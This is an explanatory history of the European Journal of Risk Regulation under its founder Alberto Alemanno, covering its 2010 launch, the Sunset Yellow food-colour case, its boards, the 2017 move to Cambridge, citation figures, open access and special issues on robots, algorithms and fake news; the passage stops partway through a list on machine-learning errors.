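# Alberto Alemanno and the European Journal of Risk Regulation

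## The founding of the journal, 2009 to 2010

The European Journal of Risk Regulation (EJRR) is a quarterly academic journal about risk regulation, the laws and other rules meant to reduce the chance or severity of harm to people, society or the environment. Alberto Alemanno, a professor of European Union law, founded it and was its first editor. The Berlin publisher Lexxion published the first issue in March 2010, and Cambridge University Press has published the journal since January 2017. At first, the journal mainly covered chemicals, food and medicines. It later published articles on robots, algorithms and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

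In 2009 Alemanno was an associate professor of law at HEC Paris, a French business school. He had come from the Court of Justice of the European Union, where he was a legal secretary (a judge's law clerk). *Alberto Alemanno*, published by HEC Paris, dates the clerkship to 2005–2009 and lists law degrees from Turin, the College of Europe and Harvard, and a doctorate from Bocconi University.

Alemanno had the idea behind the journal before it existed. In *The Shaping of European Risk Regulation by Community Courts*, Alemanno (2008) observed that the EU had built up a vast body of law on health, safety and the environment, much as the United States had in the 1960s and 1970s, although the founding treaty had not foreseen it. He gave judges much of the credit and tried to identify the features of a distinct European model in their case law. He wrote that governing risk was now "the most important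 and widespread form of EU regulation in the internal market". He used almost the same words in December 2009 in *A New Journal ("European Journal of Risk Regulation")*, where he invited the first submissions.

### One food colour, from laboratory to rulebook

EU product law separates risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of how likely and how serious a harm is. Risk management is the decision about what to do with that estimate, which in EU product safety law is a political one for public authorities. The food colour Sunset Yellow (E 110) was going through both while Alemanno prepared the journal.

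In 2007 researchers at Southampton University published a study of 153 three-year-olds and 144 eight- and nine-year-olds. The results suggested a link between hyperactivity and two mixtures of food colours with the preservative sodium benzoate. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses risks in food, reviewed the study and found limited evidence of a small effect in some children, which was not consistent across the two age groups or the two mixtures (EFSA, 2008). Because the children had taken mixtures, nobody could tell which ingredient was responsible. EFSA's panel therefore did not change the acceptable daily intake, the amount of a substance that a person can consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk to health.

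The legislators nevertheless adopted a general regulation on food additives in December 2008, and included a warning that the Parliament wanted. Foods containing any of six colours, including Sunset Yellow, must carry the words "may have an adverse effect on activity and attention in children", according to the European Parliament's *Food additives* (2008). Under the regulation, anyone approving an additive should also consider societal, economic, ethical and environmental factors and the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before scientists have established whether it is real.

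In September 2009 EFSA lowered the acceptable daily intake of Sunset Yellow from 2.5 to 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight. For a child of 20 kilograms, this reduced the acceptable amount from 50 to 20 milligrams a day. EFSA did not base the change on a link with behaviour, as it still saw no proof that any single colour affected how children behaved. The new figure was also provisional. A senior panel member explained in EFSA's *Re-evaluation of food colours* that the panel can set a temporary intake when it lacks sufficient data, as it had done here.

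In March 2012 the Commission cut the maximum permitted levels of Sunset Yellow and two other colours. Unlike an acceptable daily intake, these levels bind manufacturers. EFSA had estimated that children who consumed a lot of Sunset Yellow were generally well over the new acceptable intake. The Commission reasoned in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 232/2012* (2012) that the maximum levels should fall by the same factor as the acceptable intake, with exceptions for some traditional products that add little to exposure. A standing committee of the member states had given its opinion first, and neither the Parliament nor the Council objected. Two years later EFSA raised the acceptable intake to 4 milligrams, above its original level, as FoodNavigator reported in *EFSA declares Sunset Yellow safe and ups ADI* (2014).

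Risk assessment and risk management therefore overlap more than the terms suggest. When EFSA's scientists set a provisional limit from thin data, they were partly choosing how cautious to be. The Commission then largely adjusted its own limits in proportion to theirs. On the warning label, politicians went further than the scientists, relying on evidence that the scientists had thought too weak to justify changing the safe dose.

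Titanium dioxide, a white food colouring, is a more recent and purer case of precaution. In 2021 EFSA's experts could not rule out that it damages genetic material. They found the evidence for general toxic effects inconclusive but could not establish a safe daily intake. EFSA's *Titanium dioxide* left the response to "risk managers" at the Commission and in the member states. Those authorities agreed to remove it from food, and the withdrawal became law in January 2022, according to the Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *titanium dioxide is no longer authorised as a food*.

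### The founding editorial and its background

Alemanno (2010) signed his editorial, *The Birth of the European Journal of Risk Regulation*, from "Paris-Luxembourg-Berlin", the locations of his business school, his old court and his publisher. He began with the size of the subject. He defined risk regulation as covering threats of every kind, "industrial or natural, voluntary or involuntary", and thought it was arguably already the largest part of internal market law. In his view, the EU's risk regulation was also helping to make it a global regulator in practice, because other countries copied or followed its approach. He therefore thought that studying how the EU handles risk could teach people a good deal about European integration.

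The legal scholar Ellen Vos had looked at this body of law as a whole before Alemanno did, in a book on the institutions behind EU health and safety regulation. According to the European Sources Online summary, *Institutional frameworks of Community health and safety regulation*, she concluded that EU risk regulation was pragmatic and lacked a coherent model, although the crisis over mad cow disease might be pushing the EU towards one. Vos joined the new journal's editorial board.

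The editorial also mentioned the "institutional challenges" that risk regulation brings for EU governance. The split between assessment and management is one source of such challenges. An American report that specialists call the Red Book, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), had earlier proposed a framework made up of research, risk assessment and risk management. Congress had provided for the study after years of argument over official decisions on saccharin, nitrites, asbestos and other substances. The committee broke risk assessment into four parts, which the National Academies Press set out in *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment*:

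- hazard identification, which asks whether a substance can cause harm at all;
- dose-response assessment, which asks how the harm changes with the amount;
- exposure assessment, which asks how much of it people actually take in;
- risk characterization, which puts the answers together.

Risk management comes after the assessment. EFSA's work on Sunset Yellow follows the same pattern: it compares a safe dose with an estimate of how much children consume, then gives the comparison to the Commission.

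The EU went further than the American committee proposed by giving the two tasks to separate institutions. Agencies assess risks, and the Commission and member states decide what to do about them. Frank Press, the council's chairman, wrote in his covering letter that the report recommended "no radical changes in the organizational arrangements" for assessing risk. The committee thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which moving the work to another office would not fix.

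That can make it hard to say who is accountable for a decision, since one body supplies the reasons and another signs it. EU constitutional law makes the problem worse. *Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) traces the Meroni doctrine to a 1958 Court of Justice judgment. Under the doctrine, the EU's institutions may delegate to agencies only "clearly defined executive powers" that courts can review, not wide discretion to make policy. Agencies therefore mostly advise, draft and issue guidelines. Simoncini points out that national authorities and companies find such guidelines hard to ignore even when they are not binding, so an agency can have a good deal of power beyond its formal role.

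### The design and the first issue

Law was the core of the plan, but in the call for papers Alemanno also invited work from regulation studies, political science, risk analysis, safety science and sociology. By March 2010 the aims on the cover also included economics, cognitive psychology and the physical and life sciences. Alemanno wrote in the editorial that the rules under study could be national as well as European.

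The journal would publish research articles alongside short reports on policy developments, notes on court cases and book reviews, so that a lawyer advising a chemicals company and a political scientist would both have some reason to read the same issue. Lexxion's other English-language journals also had practitioners as readers, but most of them kept to one field, such as state aid, food law or renewable energy, while the new journal covered several. An annual subscription cost €348.

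The first issue of the European Journal of Risk Regulation (2010) opened with five articles. Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist at the European University Institute in Florence, and James Flett both wrote about the precautionary principle. Majone discussed the foundations of risk regulation in general, and Flett examined how much room World Trade Organization rules leave for European precaution. Maria Weimer wrote about animal cloning for food, in an article subtitled "The Risks of Risk Regulation in the European Union". James O'Reilly compared REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, with the American Toxic Substances Control Act, which he called a failure in his title. Jean-Philippe Montfort and three co-authors examined how REACH applies to nanomaterials, substances with particles so small that they can behave differently from the same material in bulk.

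The articles took up 58 pages. Five reports followed, on biotechnology, intellectual property, regulatory impact assessment (the study of a proposed rule's likely effects), pharmaceuticals and risk communication. Vihar Georgiev discussed two judgments on how much freedom member states have in drawing up national environmental plans. Kai Purnhagen discussed a judgment on when a product counts as a medicine because of what it does in the body. Two of the three book reviews were about the politics of food, and the third was about *Uncertain Risks Regulated*, which Vos had edited with Michelle Everson.

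People on the journal's masthead wrote nine of these fifteen pieces, including all five reports. This is not unusual for a new journal, which has to fill its pages before it is widely known. The first issue is therefore better evidence of the circle Alemanno had gathered than of wider demand for the subject.

Charles-Henri Montin, who ran a blog on regulatory reform, attended the launch on 22 March 2010 and described the discussion the next day in *New publication about European risk regulation* (Montin, 2010). Speakers talked at length about how the public perceives risks, whether or not the science supports the perception, and about how regulators should manage both the perceptions and the risks. He thought public health was the hardest area. The dispute over food colours was one example of the difficulty.

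### The boards

The call for papers named an advisory body of eleven and an editorial board of thirty. Most were academics, some of them very well known in the field, such as Majone and Jonathan Wiener of Duke Law School. The editorial board also included the heads of the legal offices of EFSA, the European Chemicals Agency and the European Medicines Agency. These agencies, whose work the journal was intended to examine, did much of the EU's risk assessment for food, chemicals and medicines. A member of the Commission's legal service sat on the advisory body, and a Commission research official sat on the editorial board.

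The boards also included people from private practice and industry. Marco Bronckers and Denis Waelbroeck, partners in law firms as well as university teachers, were advisers, and two more lawyers from large firms were on the editorial board. Reinhard Quick, also on the editorial board, ran the Brussels office of VCI, the German chemical industry's association. By the time the first issue appeared, the advisory board also included Thomas Werlen of the drug company Novartis. Judging by the printed affiliations, neither version of the boards had anyone from a consumer, patient or environmental organisation. Their absence is odd given that Alemanno later founded The Good Lobby, which works to give civil society more influence in lobbying.

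Alemanno wanted this mix. The stated aim was to balance theory against the needs of practitioners, especially people who draft rules or advise companies on them. Lexxion was more ambitious in an advertisement in the journal's third issue, where it promised that the journal would bring lawyers together with other "stakeholders" and so let them lay "the foundations for a new discipline: European Law of Risk Regulation". Vos's finding that EU risk regulation lacked a coherent model casts doubt on that ambition, since there may be less for one discipline to unify than the advertisement implied. There is no evidence that regulators and regulated firms softened what the journal printed about them, and a name on a board is weak evidence of influence over any particular article.

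### The aims then and now

The subjects in the 2009 call were chemicals, nanomaterials, pharmaceuticals, food and feed, cosmetics and medical devices, pollution, climate change, industrial accidents, lifestyle risks and public health. Nearly all concern physical harm to the body or the environment. The list did not include data protection, artificial intelligence or any other software.

The current aims of the European Journal of Risk Regulation list privacy alongside health, safety and the environment as things that regulation protects. The list of topics now begins with new technologies, and financial regulation, natural disasters and terrorism have been added. Food and pharmaceuticals remain, but chemicals and climate change are no longer named. The geographic scope has also widened, from EU law with some attention to the world beyond it, to risk regulation "globally".

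Some of this was already implied in the founding editorial. Alemanno wrote about "security" as well as safety, and his definition of risk regulation covered every kind of threat to individuals and society, which is broad enough to include terrorism and data leaks. Privacy is the bigger change, because a food colour has a safe dose, at least in principle, and surveillance has no equivalent.

The same statement of aims dates the journal's work of "connecting scholars and practitioners" to 2009, a year before the first issue. The editors do not explain the date there, but the call for papers suggests that they were counting from when the journal was being set up. By December 2009 it had a name, an editor, two boards and a deadline of 30 January for the first issue, and its editors were to begin reviewing submissions on 10 December.

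## The move to Cambridge in 2017 and the journal's standing

Lexxion published the journal's first seven volumes. Cambridge University Press took over on 1 January 2017, starting with volume 8, according to the register of journal transfers kept by ISSN (2016), the international system for numbering periodicals. Only Cambridge was to hold the archive. Majone's and Flett's articles on precaution, from the first issue, are now on Cambridge's website.

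The journal's day-to-day running seems to have moved too. In 2016 its executive editor, Cliff Wirajendi, had a Lexxion address in Berlin. A year later he was managing editor, with an address at HEC Paris, Alemanno's school.

The European Journal of Risk Regulation published its *Cambridge Inaugural Issue* in March 2017. In the editorial, Alemanno linked the move to the growth of the subject, which now covered more countries and disciplines. He gave no commercial reason and wrote mostly about politics. After the British and American campaigns of 2016, he thought that people were systematically questioning the facts on which public decisions rest, and he was especially worried about organised manipulation and conspiracy theories. Oxford Dictionaries had just made "post-truth" its word of the year. Alemanno wanted researchers to engage more with people outside academia. In his view, events had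 unfortunately proved the journal right to cross disciplines and try to meet society's needs.

In 2010 Alemanno had presented risk regulation as a huge body of law that could teach people about European integration. In 2017 he gave the study of it a new emphasis, presenting it as partly a defence of facts, and he returned to false news in an editorial the next year. But many of the disputes that the journal covers are about what to do when evidence is limited. For example, the European Parliament's warning label for food colours went beyond the scientific advice but did not rest on invented facts. Anyone who treats every departure from scientific advice as post-truth politics would also have to reject the precautionary principle. Alemanno did not go that far, but he did not explain how to distinguish post-truth politics from precaution.

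### The new boards

Alemanno described the new editorial board as diverse, gender-balanced and drawn from virtually all over the world, but the printed lists only partly support this. In the journal's second issue of 2016, three of the 26 members of the editorial board had a post outside Europe. In 2017, six of 29 did, with new members in Melbourne, Tokyo and Florida but none in Africa or Latin America. Six of the nine senior editors were women, but only seven of the 29 board members and none of the nine advisers were.

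The mix of professions on the boards changed more than the geography. The boards became more academic at a time when Alemanno was urging academics to engage more with the world outside universities. Eight people on the editorial and advisory boards gave a law firm as an affiliation in 2016, but only two did in 2017. The members from EFSA, the European Chemicals Agency and the German chemical industry's association had also left, as had the Commission lawyer on the advisory board. The European Medicines Agency still had a lawyer, Alessandro Spina, among the senior editors.

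One of the new case commentary editors, Laurens Ankersmit, worked for ClientEarth, an environmental law charity. The boards of 2009 and 2010 had nobody from such an organisation. The chemical industry's representative was also gone, so there was less reason to suspect the journal of giving a seat to regulated firms but not to the people they affect.

### The essays on risk regulation as a field

Alemanno gave most of the Cambridge issue to personal essays by members of the boards. He asked them how they had come to risk regulation, how they would define research on it, and what that research should become. He counted 20 essays, although the table of contents lists 21. The essays fill 117 pages, about three times as many as the two research articles that follow.

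The authors disagreed about what risk regulation was, though nearly all of them helped to run a journal about it and so had good reason to believe in it as a field. Ellen Vos treated it as an established subject. By her account, scholars had studied EU risk regulation for nearly three decades, at first in terms of the safety of products and people and only later in terms of risk.

In *Risks and Risk Regulation*, Francis Snyder (2017), a law professor and one of the journal's advisers, recalled being "initially bemused" by risk regulation as an academic field. He had reacted the same way to the "risk society", the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a society preoccupied with dangers of its own making. Snyder accepted that the risks were real. He pointed out that the market economy had spread many of them from wealthier countries to much of the world, and he wanted research on newer technologies,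 including robots and artificial intelligence.

Lucas Bergkamp, a lawyer at the firm Hunton & Williams, had dealt with risk regulation in virtually all of his academic and professional work. In *The reality of risk regulation*, Bergkamp (2017) offered a tentative definition to separate it from other kinds of regulation, but admitted that the breadth that makes the area interesting also makes it hard to define precisely.

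Oliver Bartlett, then an early-career academic in Liverpool, was happy to leave the field's boundary open. He had entered the field almost by accident, through a supervisor who worked on public health law. In *An Early Career Perspective on Risk Regulation*, Bartlett (2017) wrote that risk regulation "must mean many things to many people", and he thought this made it more rewarding to study. He defined it as a continuing process of debate and evaluation through which a society works out what helps or harms its continued success, and makes rules and values to match.

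That definition is too wide to mark out a field, since it could cover criminal law, taxation and schooling. On Bartlett's account, risk regulation is closer to a way of looking at law in general, while Bergkamp and Vos both saw it as a subject with its own content.

The political scientists Alessia Damonte, Claire Dunlop and Claudio Radaelli wrote about regulatory reform instead. They also declined to tell a personal story, because they thought their joint effort mattered more than any one career. In their view, social science research often has an impact when a group works on the same questions for a long time.

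Lexxion had once advertised the journal as a way to lay the foundations of a new discipline, but seven years later the journal's editors and advisers had no common definition of the subject. They worked together anyway. A journal can do well by bringing several disciplines together without founding a new one, so this journal's success is weak evidence that "risk regulation" refers to a single subject.

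The authors also differed on the purpose of the research. Bartlett wanted it to help prevent powerful companies from exploiting vulnerable people, for example by advertising alcohol and food to children or designing cigarettes to keep addicted smokers buying. He cited a World Health Organization estimate that non-communicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes kill about 36 million people a year, 63% of all deaths. He linked these diseases to tobacco, alcohol, unhealthy food and inactivity, and argued that governments should change the surroundings that encourage these habits. He planned to study how far such protection can go before it becomes paternalism, and what part courts should play in deciding that.

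Bergkamp was more worried about the regulation, which he expected to grow in scope and intrusiveness if current trends continued. He discussed five risks that risk regulation itself creates. Wiener (2017), in *Risk Regulation and Future Learning*, made the related point in a footnote that solving one risk may create others, so anyone learning from past rules has to look at all the important outcomes. Jonathan Wiener had worked on environmental matters at the US Justice Department and then as an economist at the White House's Council of Economic Advisers.

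These positions are compatible in principle, since a ban on alcohol advertising could protect children and still have costs that its supporters overlooked. But a researcher following Bartlett would start with what companies do to people, while one following Bergkamp would start with what regulators do and whose evidence they rely on. Bergkamp also wanted closer study of the role of activism, which would presumably cover scholars who took up Alemanno's call to engage with the public.

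Bartlett's career is an example of Alemanno's influence beyond his own articles. In 2012, before starting his doctorate, Bartlett presented his master's research at an HEC Paris conference that Alemanno organised with Amandine Garde, Bartlett's supervisor. Bartlett credited the invitation with giving him the confidence to do research in the field. By 2017 he was editing the journal's case commentaries.

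The rest of the issue kept the old format. Martin Weber and two co-authors studied review clauses, which require a later check on how an EU law is working, and found that legislators had used them inconsistently since 2004. Karina Hester and colleagues asked how far makers of nanomaterials might be liable for environmental damage, and whether they could insure against it. The issue also included reports on tobacco control and on Chile's prosecution of Kellogg's and Nestlé over cartoons that appeal to children. The two case commentaries covered food labels and whether dynamic IP addresses count as personal data.

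### Writing about events as they happened

Two of the 2017 essays alluded to Donald Trump in their titles. Alemanno had been responding to the news in his own work since the journal began. In April 2010, weeks after the first issue, ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace. That year he organised a workshop on the crisis at HEC Paris, called "Emergency Regulation under the Threat of a Catastrophe". HEC Paris also lists a book he edited on "emergency risk regulation", *Governing Disasters*.

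Risk assessment and risk management are especially hard to keep separate in an emergency. With Sunset Yellow, almost five years passed between the Southampton study and the Commission's lower limits, which gave scientists time to report and officials time to consider their findings. Aviation authorities facing an ash cloud had days at most. With planes already grounded, they had to decide how much ash an aircraft could safely fly through.

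In 2016 Alemanno and Alexia Herwig of the University of Antwerp edited a symposium in the journal on leaked papers from the talks on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a proposed trade agreement between the EU and the United States. The talks mattered for risk regulation because the two sides were discussing how to bring their rules closer together, including rules on food and medicines. The symposium had eleven short contributions in 58 pages. Ronny Patz wrote about the effects of leaks in EU politics, and Vigjilenca Abazi about how confidential negotiations affect public trust. Alan Matthews wrote about food safety in "Much Ado About Nothing?", and others covered areas such as medicines, finance and geographical indications, which protect product names tied to a place.

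Alemanno's own five-page contribution called in its subtitle for an end to TTIP's "many informational asymmetries", meaning that some stakeholders in the talks knew much more than others. That demand was already close to the cause of his organisation, The Good Lobby. He published three other articles on TTIP in 2015 and 2016, all in other law journals, and one of them was 34 pages long. On trade, at least, he seems to have used his own journal for quick comment and sent longer work elsewhere.

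The symposium also led to the appointment of two senior editors in 2017, Abazi and Herwig. Herwig had been one of the journal's correspondents.

In June 2020 Alemanno wrote an eight-page editorial on the pandemic, *Taming COVID-19 by Regulation*, subtitled "An Opportunity for Self-Reflection". The pandemic had raised the same problem as the ash cloud on a far larger scale, as governments closed schools and borders while scientists were still learning how the virus spread. He had also asked the boards for scholarly self-reflection in 2017, and both times he treated a political shock as a reason for researchers to examine their own work as well as the government's.

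### Citations and rankings

In the 2017 editorial Alemanno mentioned the journal's "excellent rankings" but gave no figures. The available numbers are more modest. Rankless' *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, a page of citation statistics stored in February 2026, lists 615 papers in the last decade and about 3,700 citations to them, or roughly six per paper. An average like this can result from a few heavily cited articles and many with almost no citations. Rankless warns that its source, the open database OpenAlex, has incomplete records and sometimes confuses authors.

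The same service lists the journal's ten most active authors. Six of them were on its masthead in 2017: Alemanno, his deputies Adam Burgess and Stijn Smismans, and the board members Ragnar Löfstedt, Łukasz Gruszczyński and Ignacio Carreño. The journal has found many more authors since its first issue, when insiders wrote most of the pieces, but the people who run it are still among its main contributors. This is partly because regular correspondents write many of the short reports.

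Researcher.Life's *European Journal of Risk Regulation* gives three further measures:

- a CiteScore of 2.6, which is the average number of citations per document over a four-year period;
- a SNIP of 1.33, which adjusts for how often researchers in a field cite one another, so that 1 is roughly average;
- a place in the third quarter of law journals on the SCImago ranking, which gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals.

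The second figure makes the journal look better than average, while the third puts it in the lower half. Both can be correct because they measure different things. Researcher.Life gives no year for any of the figures, so readers can't fairly compare them with another journal's current scores. It also reports that Web of Science, a selective database, indexes the journal. Indexing makes articles easier to find but is little evidence of any one article's quality.

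Judging by these figures, scholars appear to use the journal regularly, though it is some way from the top of the law rankings. The figures are a poor measure of whether Alemanno reached the officials, companies and company lawyers he wanted as readers, because someone who drafts a regulation after reading a report in the journal will usually not cite it. In 2017 he argued that the short reports were especially useful for teaching and for keeping practitioners up to date, and that countless students had begun dissertations after coming across one. That is plausible, but he gave no count of such students, and citation databases can't provide one.

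### Open access and the present editor

A practitioner without a university library used to need a subscription, which in 2016 cost €407 a year for either the print or the online edition. The European Journal of Risk Regulation announced that it would be fully open access from the 2025 volume. Cambridge has made every article accepted from 12 December 2024 free to read online under a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse on stated conditions. Some articles were free before then, including Bartlett's essay, but Wiener's, in the same issue, was still behind a paywall in October 2024.

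Open access moves the cost from readers to authors, their universities or their funders. Many universities have agreements with Cambridge that cover the publication fee. Authors without such an agreement can pay from a grant, and Cambridge waives the fee for those who have neither and request a waiver. In March 2025 the journal's page referred to payment from "grant or other funds". By April the journal had narrowed this to authors "with third-party funding", which makes it clearer that it does not expect scholars to pay the fee themselves.

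Free access may matter more than a better ranking for a journal that wants to reach people outside universities. It removes a practical obstacle for ministry officials and small charities, though they won't necessarily read a law journal just because it is free.

Cambridge owns the journal as well as publishing it, according to a copy of the journal's *About this journal* page stored in April 2025. Alemanno has remained in charge of the content. The journal's *err volume 14 issue 4 cover and front matter*, from 2023, lists him as editor-in-chief and Wirajendi as managing editor, as in 2017. The journal's website still listed Alemanno as editor in April 2025, and HEC Paris described him as founder and editor-in-chief in June 2026. A July 2026 copy of the journal's page lists no editor, but this does not show that he has left.

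His own research has since shifted to other subjects. HEC Paris describes his current project as a study of the people's place in European integration, and the articles it lists from 2021 are about citizen participation and the Conference on the Future of Europe.

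## Special issues on robots, algorithms and platforms, 2016 to 2022

Between 2016 and 2022 the journal published at least five collections of articles on robots, algorithms, online platforms and other new technology, although Alemanno's 2009 list of subjects had not included software. Guest editors, scholars who choose and arrange articles on one theme, assembled most of them. The AI Act was not yet law, so many contributors asked how far existing law on companies, accidents or discrimination could deal with these technologies. Alemanno's own main piece on digital technology in these years was a 2018 editorial on fake news.

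### Robots and the law in 2016

Thomas Burri and Isabelle Wildhaber edited "The Man and the Machine", five articles from a conference at the University of St. Gallen in June 2015. In their *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Man and the Machine* (2016), they explained that the conference was about the broader implications of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and autonomous robots and vehicles.

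Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, made the boldest argument. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), he accepted that no law recognises a computer program as a person, but thought that American company law already lets a program do much of what a legal person can do, such as owning property and making contracts. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of business whose founders set most of its internal rules in an "operating agreement". Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, restated the method in four steps:

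1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company the system's hardware and any intellectual property that covers it.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

From then on, the system's decisions legally count as the company's. The system doesn't have to be intelligent. One of Bayern's examples is a simple online broker for computing power. It would need some way to hire a lawyer, because otherwise anyone who sued it could win by default, but the founder could arrange for one in advance.

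The fourth step is the most doubtful. Under a model statute for American states, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. As an alternative, Bayern suggested that the founder create two companies, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would then have a member, although no human would belong to either.

The lawyer Matt Scherer objected that courts would not let a company continue after its only member had left. Another critic, Lynn LoPucki, wrote that the survival of the human race might depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. Bayern replied that one-person companies had also once looked like a loophole. He thought one willing state would be enough, because American courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

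Both sides are partly predicting how judges would rule, and the wording of a statute can't settle that. Bayern also accepted that legislatures could repeal the provisions he relied on, and that regulators could still restrict such a company or seek to dissolve it. These limits make the idea less alarming than LoPucki feared, but the company would still have no owner or director for a regulator to hold responsible.

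The article was about American law, and the *Stanford Technology Law Review* also published it. A year later, *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017), which the guest editor co-wrote, considered how German, Swiss and UK company law might also accommodate an autonomous system.

Self-driving cars were a more immediate problem, because manufacturers had announced fully automated models for 2020. Lohmann (2016), in *Liability Issues Concerning Self-Driving Vehicles*, asked who should pay when one injures somebody. In most European countries the vehicle's holder, the person who uses it at their own expense, is strictly liable, so they must pay even if they did nothing wrong. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim from the holder or the holder's insurer, whether a person or a computer was driving. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer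 by showing that the car was defective.

Lohmann expected manufacturers to bear more of the cost, because without human drivers a larger share of crashes would come from technical faults. They could face more liability even if their cars crashed less often. She thought this fair, since manufacturers have the most control over a car's safety and can pass some of the cost on to buyers.

Lohmann's solution depends on proof of a defect, though, and she acknowledged that an injured person would find one hard to detect and prove in court. Insurers have more resources but would face the same technical problem. If insurers often failed, holders would pay through their premiums and manufacturers would have less reason to improve their software. Lohmann expected data recorders in cars to supply much of the evidence, but warned that they raise privacy problems.

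Burri's own article, *The Politics of Robot Autonomy* (2016), compared two ideas of robot autonomy. The technical idea concerns what engineers can program now, and the philosophical one is an attempt to anticipate how robots will evolve. Burri thought that neither was necessarily truer. He observed both at the Darpa Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the American military's research agency, and in the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons. At the contest, a member of the University of Bonn's team, whose robot finished fourth, told him that it had very little autonomy because the rules hardly rewarded it. Engineers sometimes choose less autonomy than they could build, and people who forecast ever more independent robots can easily overlook this.

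Of the other two articles, Madeleine de Cock Buning's was about how EU intellectual property law should treat creative works made by machines. In *The Pros and Cons of Legal Automation and its Governance*, Pagallo and Durante (2016) examined the effects of building legal rules into technology so that machines can process and enforce them. They saw benefits and drawbacks, but denied that such automation is neutral, because it changes the setting in which people deal with one another. They wanted a good mix of automation and public deliberation.

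All five articles were about law or policy, although the conference had been interdisciplinary "by design". Burri and Wildhaber admitted in a footnote that they had not achieved this aim in the publication, because authors "are often bound to serve their disciplinary audiences". A paper on programming machines to behave ethically went to a robotics journal, and one on responsibility for autonomous weapons went to *Research and Politics*. Two years later the European Journal of Risk Regulation still called itself an "interdisciplinary forum". Alemanno could not remove the need to serve disciplinary audiences by inviting other disciplines to contribute, since a roboticist presumably gains more from an article that other roboticists will read.

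Maria Weimer, who had written about animal cloning in the first issue, edited another 2016 special issue with Luisa Marin. It examined how law responds to emerging technologies and came from a Utrecht University conference on "Law and the Risk Society". In their editorial for that issue, Alemanno and Wirajendi praised the contributions for showing that law and technology influence each other. Sofia Ranchordás edited a third collection that year, on the sharing economy, in which platforms such as Airbnb and Uber connect customers with people who offer rooms or rides.

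Alemanno deserves credit for giving these collections space, but others did much of the selection. The St. Gallen organisers issued their call for papers in autumn 2014, well before the journal published the results. Some guest editors also helped run the journal, either at the time or later. By March 2019, its masthead listed Weimer as a deputy editor-in-chief and Burri as a member of the editorial board.

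### Alemanno's editorial on fake news

In March 2018 Alemanno published "How to Counter Fake News?", an editorial about false stories on social media. He began by noting that the term had no agreed definition. He was most persuaded by the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, who limited it to news articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false" and could mislead readers. In 2017 he had not offered a way to tell post-truth politics from precaution. This definition suggests one, because weak evidence is not the same as a verifiable falsehood.

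Alemanno sorted the possible responses into three groups:

- **The state polices the news itself.** The EU's Disinformation Review, a network of more than 400 experts, journalists, officials and organisations, reported misleading articles to officials and the public. Alemanno had asked the EU's diplomatic service how it identified disinformation, and the reply gave no clear criteria. He worried that the project was unfair to the outlets it listed.
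- **The law penalises people or companies that spread illegal or false content.** Germany gave social networks 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts, with fines that could reach €50 million. An Italian bill would have fined people up to €5,000 for posting or sharing false news.
- **Platforms surround a disputed story with other articles.** Facebook was testing this with a feature called "Related Articles", which showed further reporting and fact-checks directly below the story.

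He favoured the last approach and suggested that the law could require it of virtually all social networks. He quoted the UN's Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression, who expected companies to avoid fines under the German law by taking down posts that drew complaints. Alemanno himself saw a clear risk in a French plan to let judges remove fake news during elections, because a government could use it to restrict its opponents' speech. Removal also tends to come after a story has already spread, and labelling a story as fake can give it more publicity. Adding context leaves the story up and, in his view, does not necessarily require the platform to judge whether it is true.

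That last point is doubtful, because someone, or some algorithm, still has to decide which stories are disputed and which articles to show beside them. Alemanno acknowledged that the choice of articles raised a question of algorithmic accountability, but thought the experiment worthwhile. The Next Web (2018), a technology news site, pointed out that a platform adding "alternative views" to every story could place fake news beside genuine reporting.

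In his conclusion, he blamed an advertising market in which platforms earn money from views and clicks, and criticised the proposed laws for ignoring it. His preferred solution, "Related Articles", does not change that market either, although he hoped it would set a precedent for putting users' interests ahead of advertising.

### The 2019 symposium and Buiten on transparency

Marta Kołacz and Alberto Quintavalla of Erasmus University Rotterdam edited a symposium on disruptive technology in March 2019, which was partly about who should make the rules. In *Law in the Face of Disruptive Technology, An Introduction*, they asked whether such innovations need new norms, which legal instruments can deal with them, and whether existing principles provide enough certainty. They thanked Wirajendi, the managing editor, for his "prompt and steady support", which suggests he handled much of the practical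 work with guest editors.

In an article with Orlin Yalnazov, they argued that courts are better at regulating "risky" innovations and legislatures at regulating "uncertain" ones. They based this on how much it costs judges and legislators to get information. They used self-driving cars and 3D printing as examples, and thought people were reasonably well informed about the first but less so about the second.

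Two of the other articles broadly fit this argument. Liam Wells thought courts could regulate Airbnb lets well, because the parties to a dispute bring private information and development plans supply the rest. Klaus Heine and Shu Li found that 3D printing leaves courts short of information, which makes it hard to identify who is responsible for a harmful product.

Miriam Buiten's *Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was also about information. Public bodies had been calling for explainable AI. A House of Lords committee, for example, thought it unacceptable to use a system that substantially affected someone's life unless the system could produce a full explanation of its decisions. Buiten asked what such a requirement would mean and whether anyone could use the explanations.

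She thought that "AI" was too vague to be the target of a law. People define it by its autonomy or its resemblance to human intelligence, but their view of what counts changes as machines improve. Researchers once regarded chess programs as AI, for instance, and later came to see chess as a fairly easy problem for a computer. The AI Act has since defined AI in law anyway. Buiten preferred to focus on machine-learning algorithms, which derive rules from examples, and on the places where errors enter:

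- **Data.** If employers have mostly hired men, a hiring algorithm may learn that men are better candidates.
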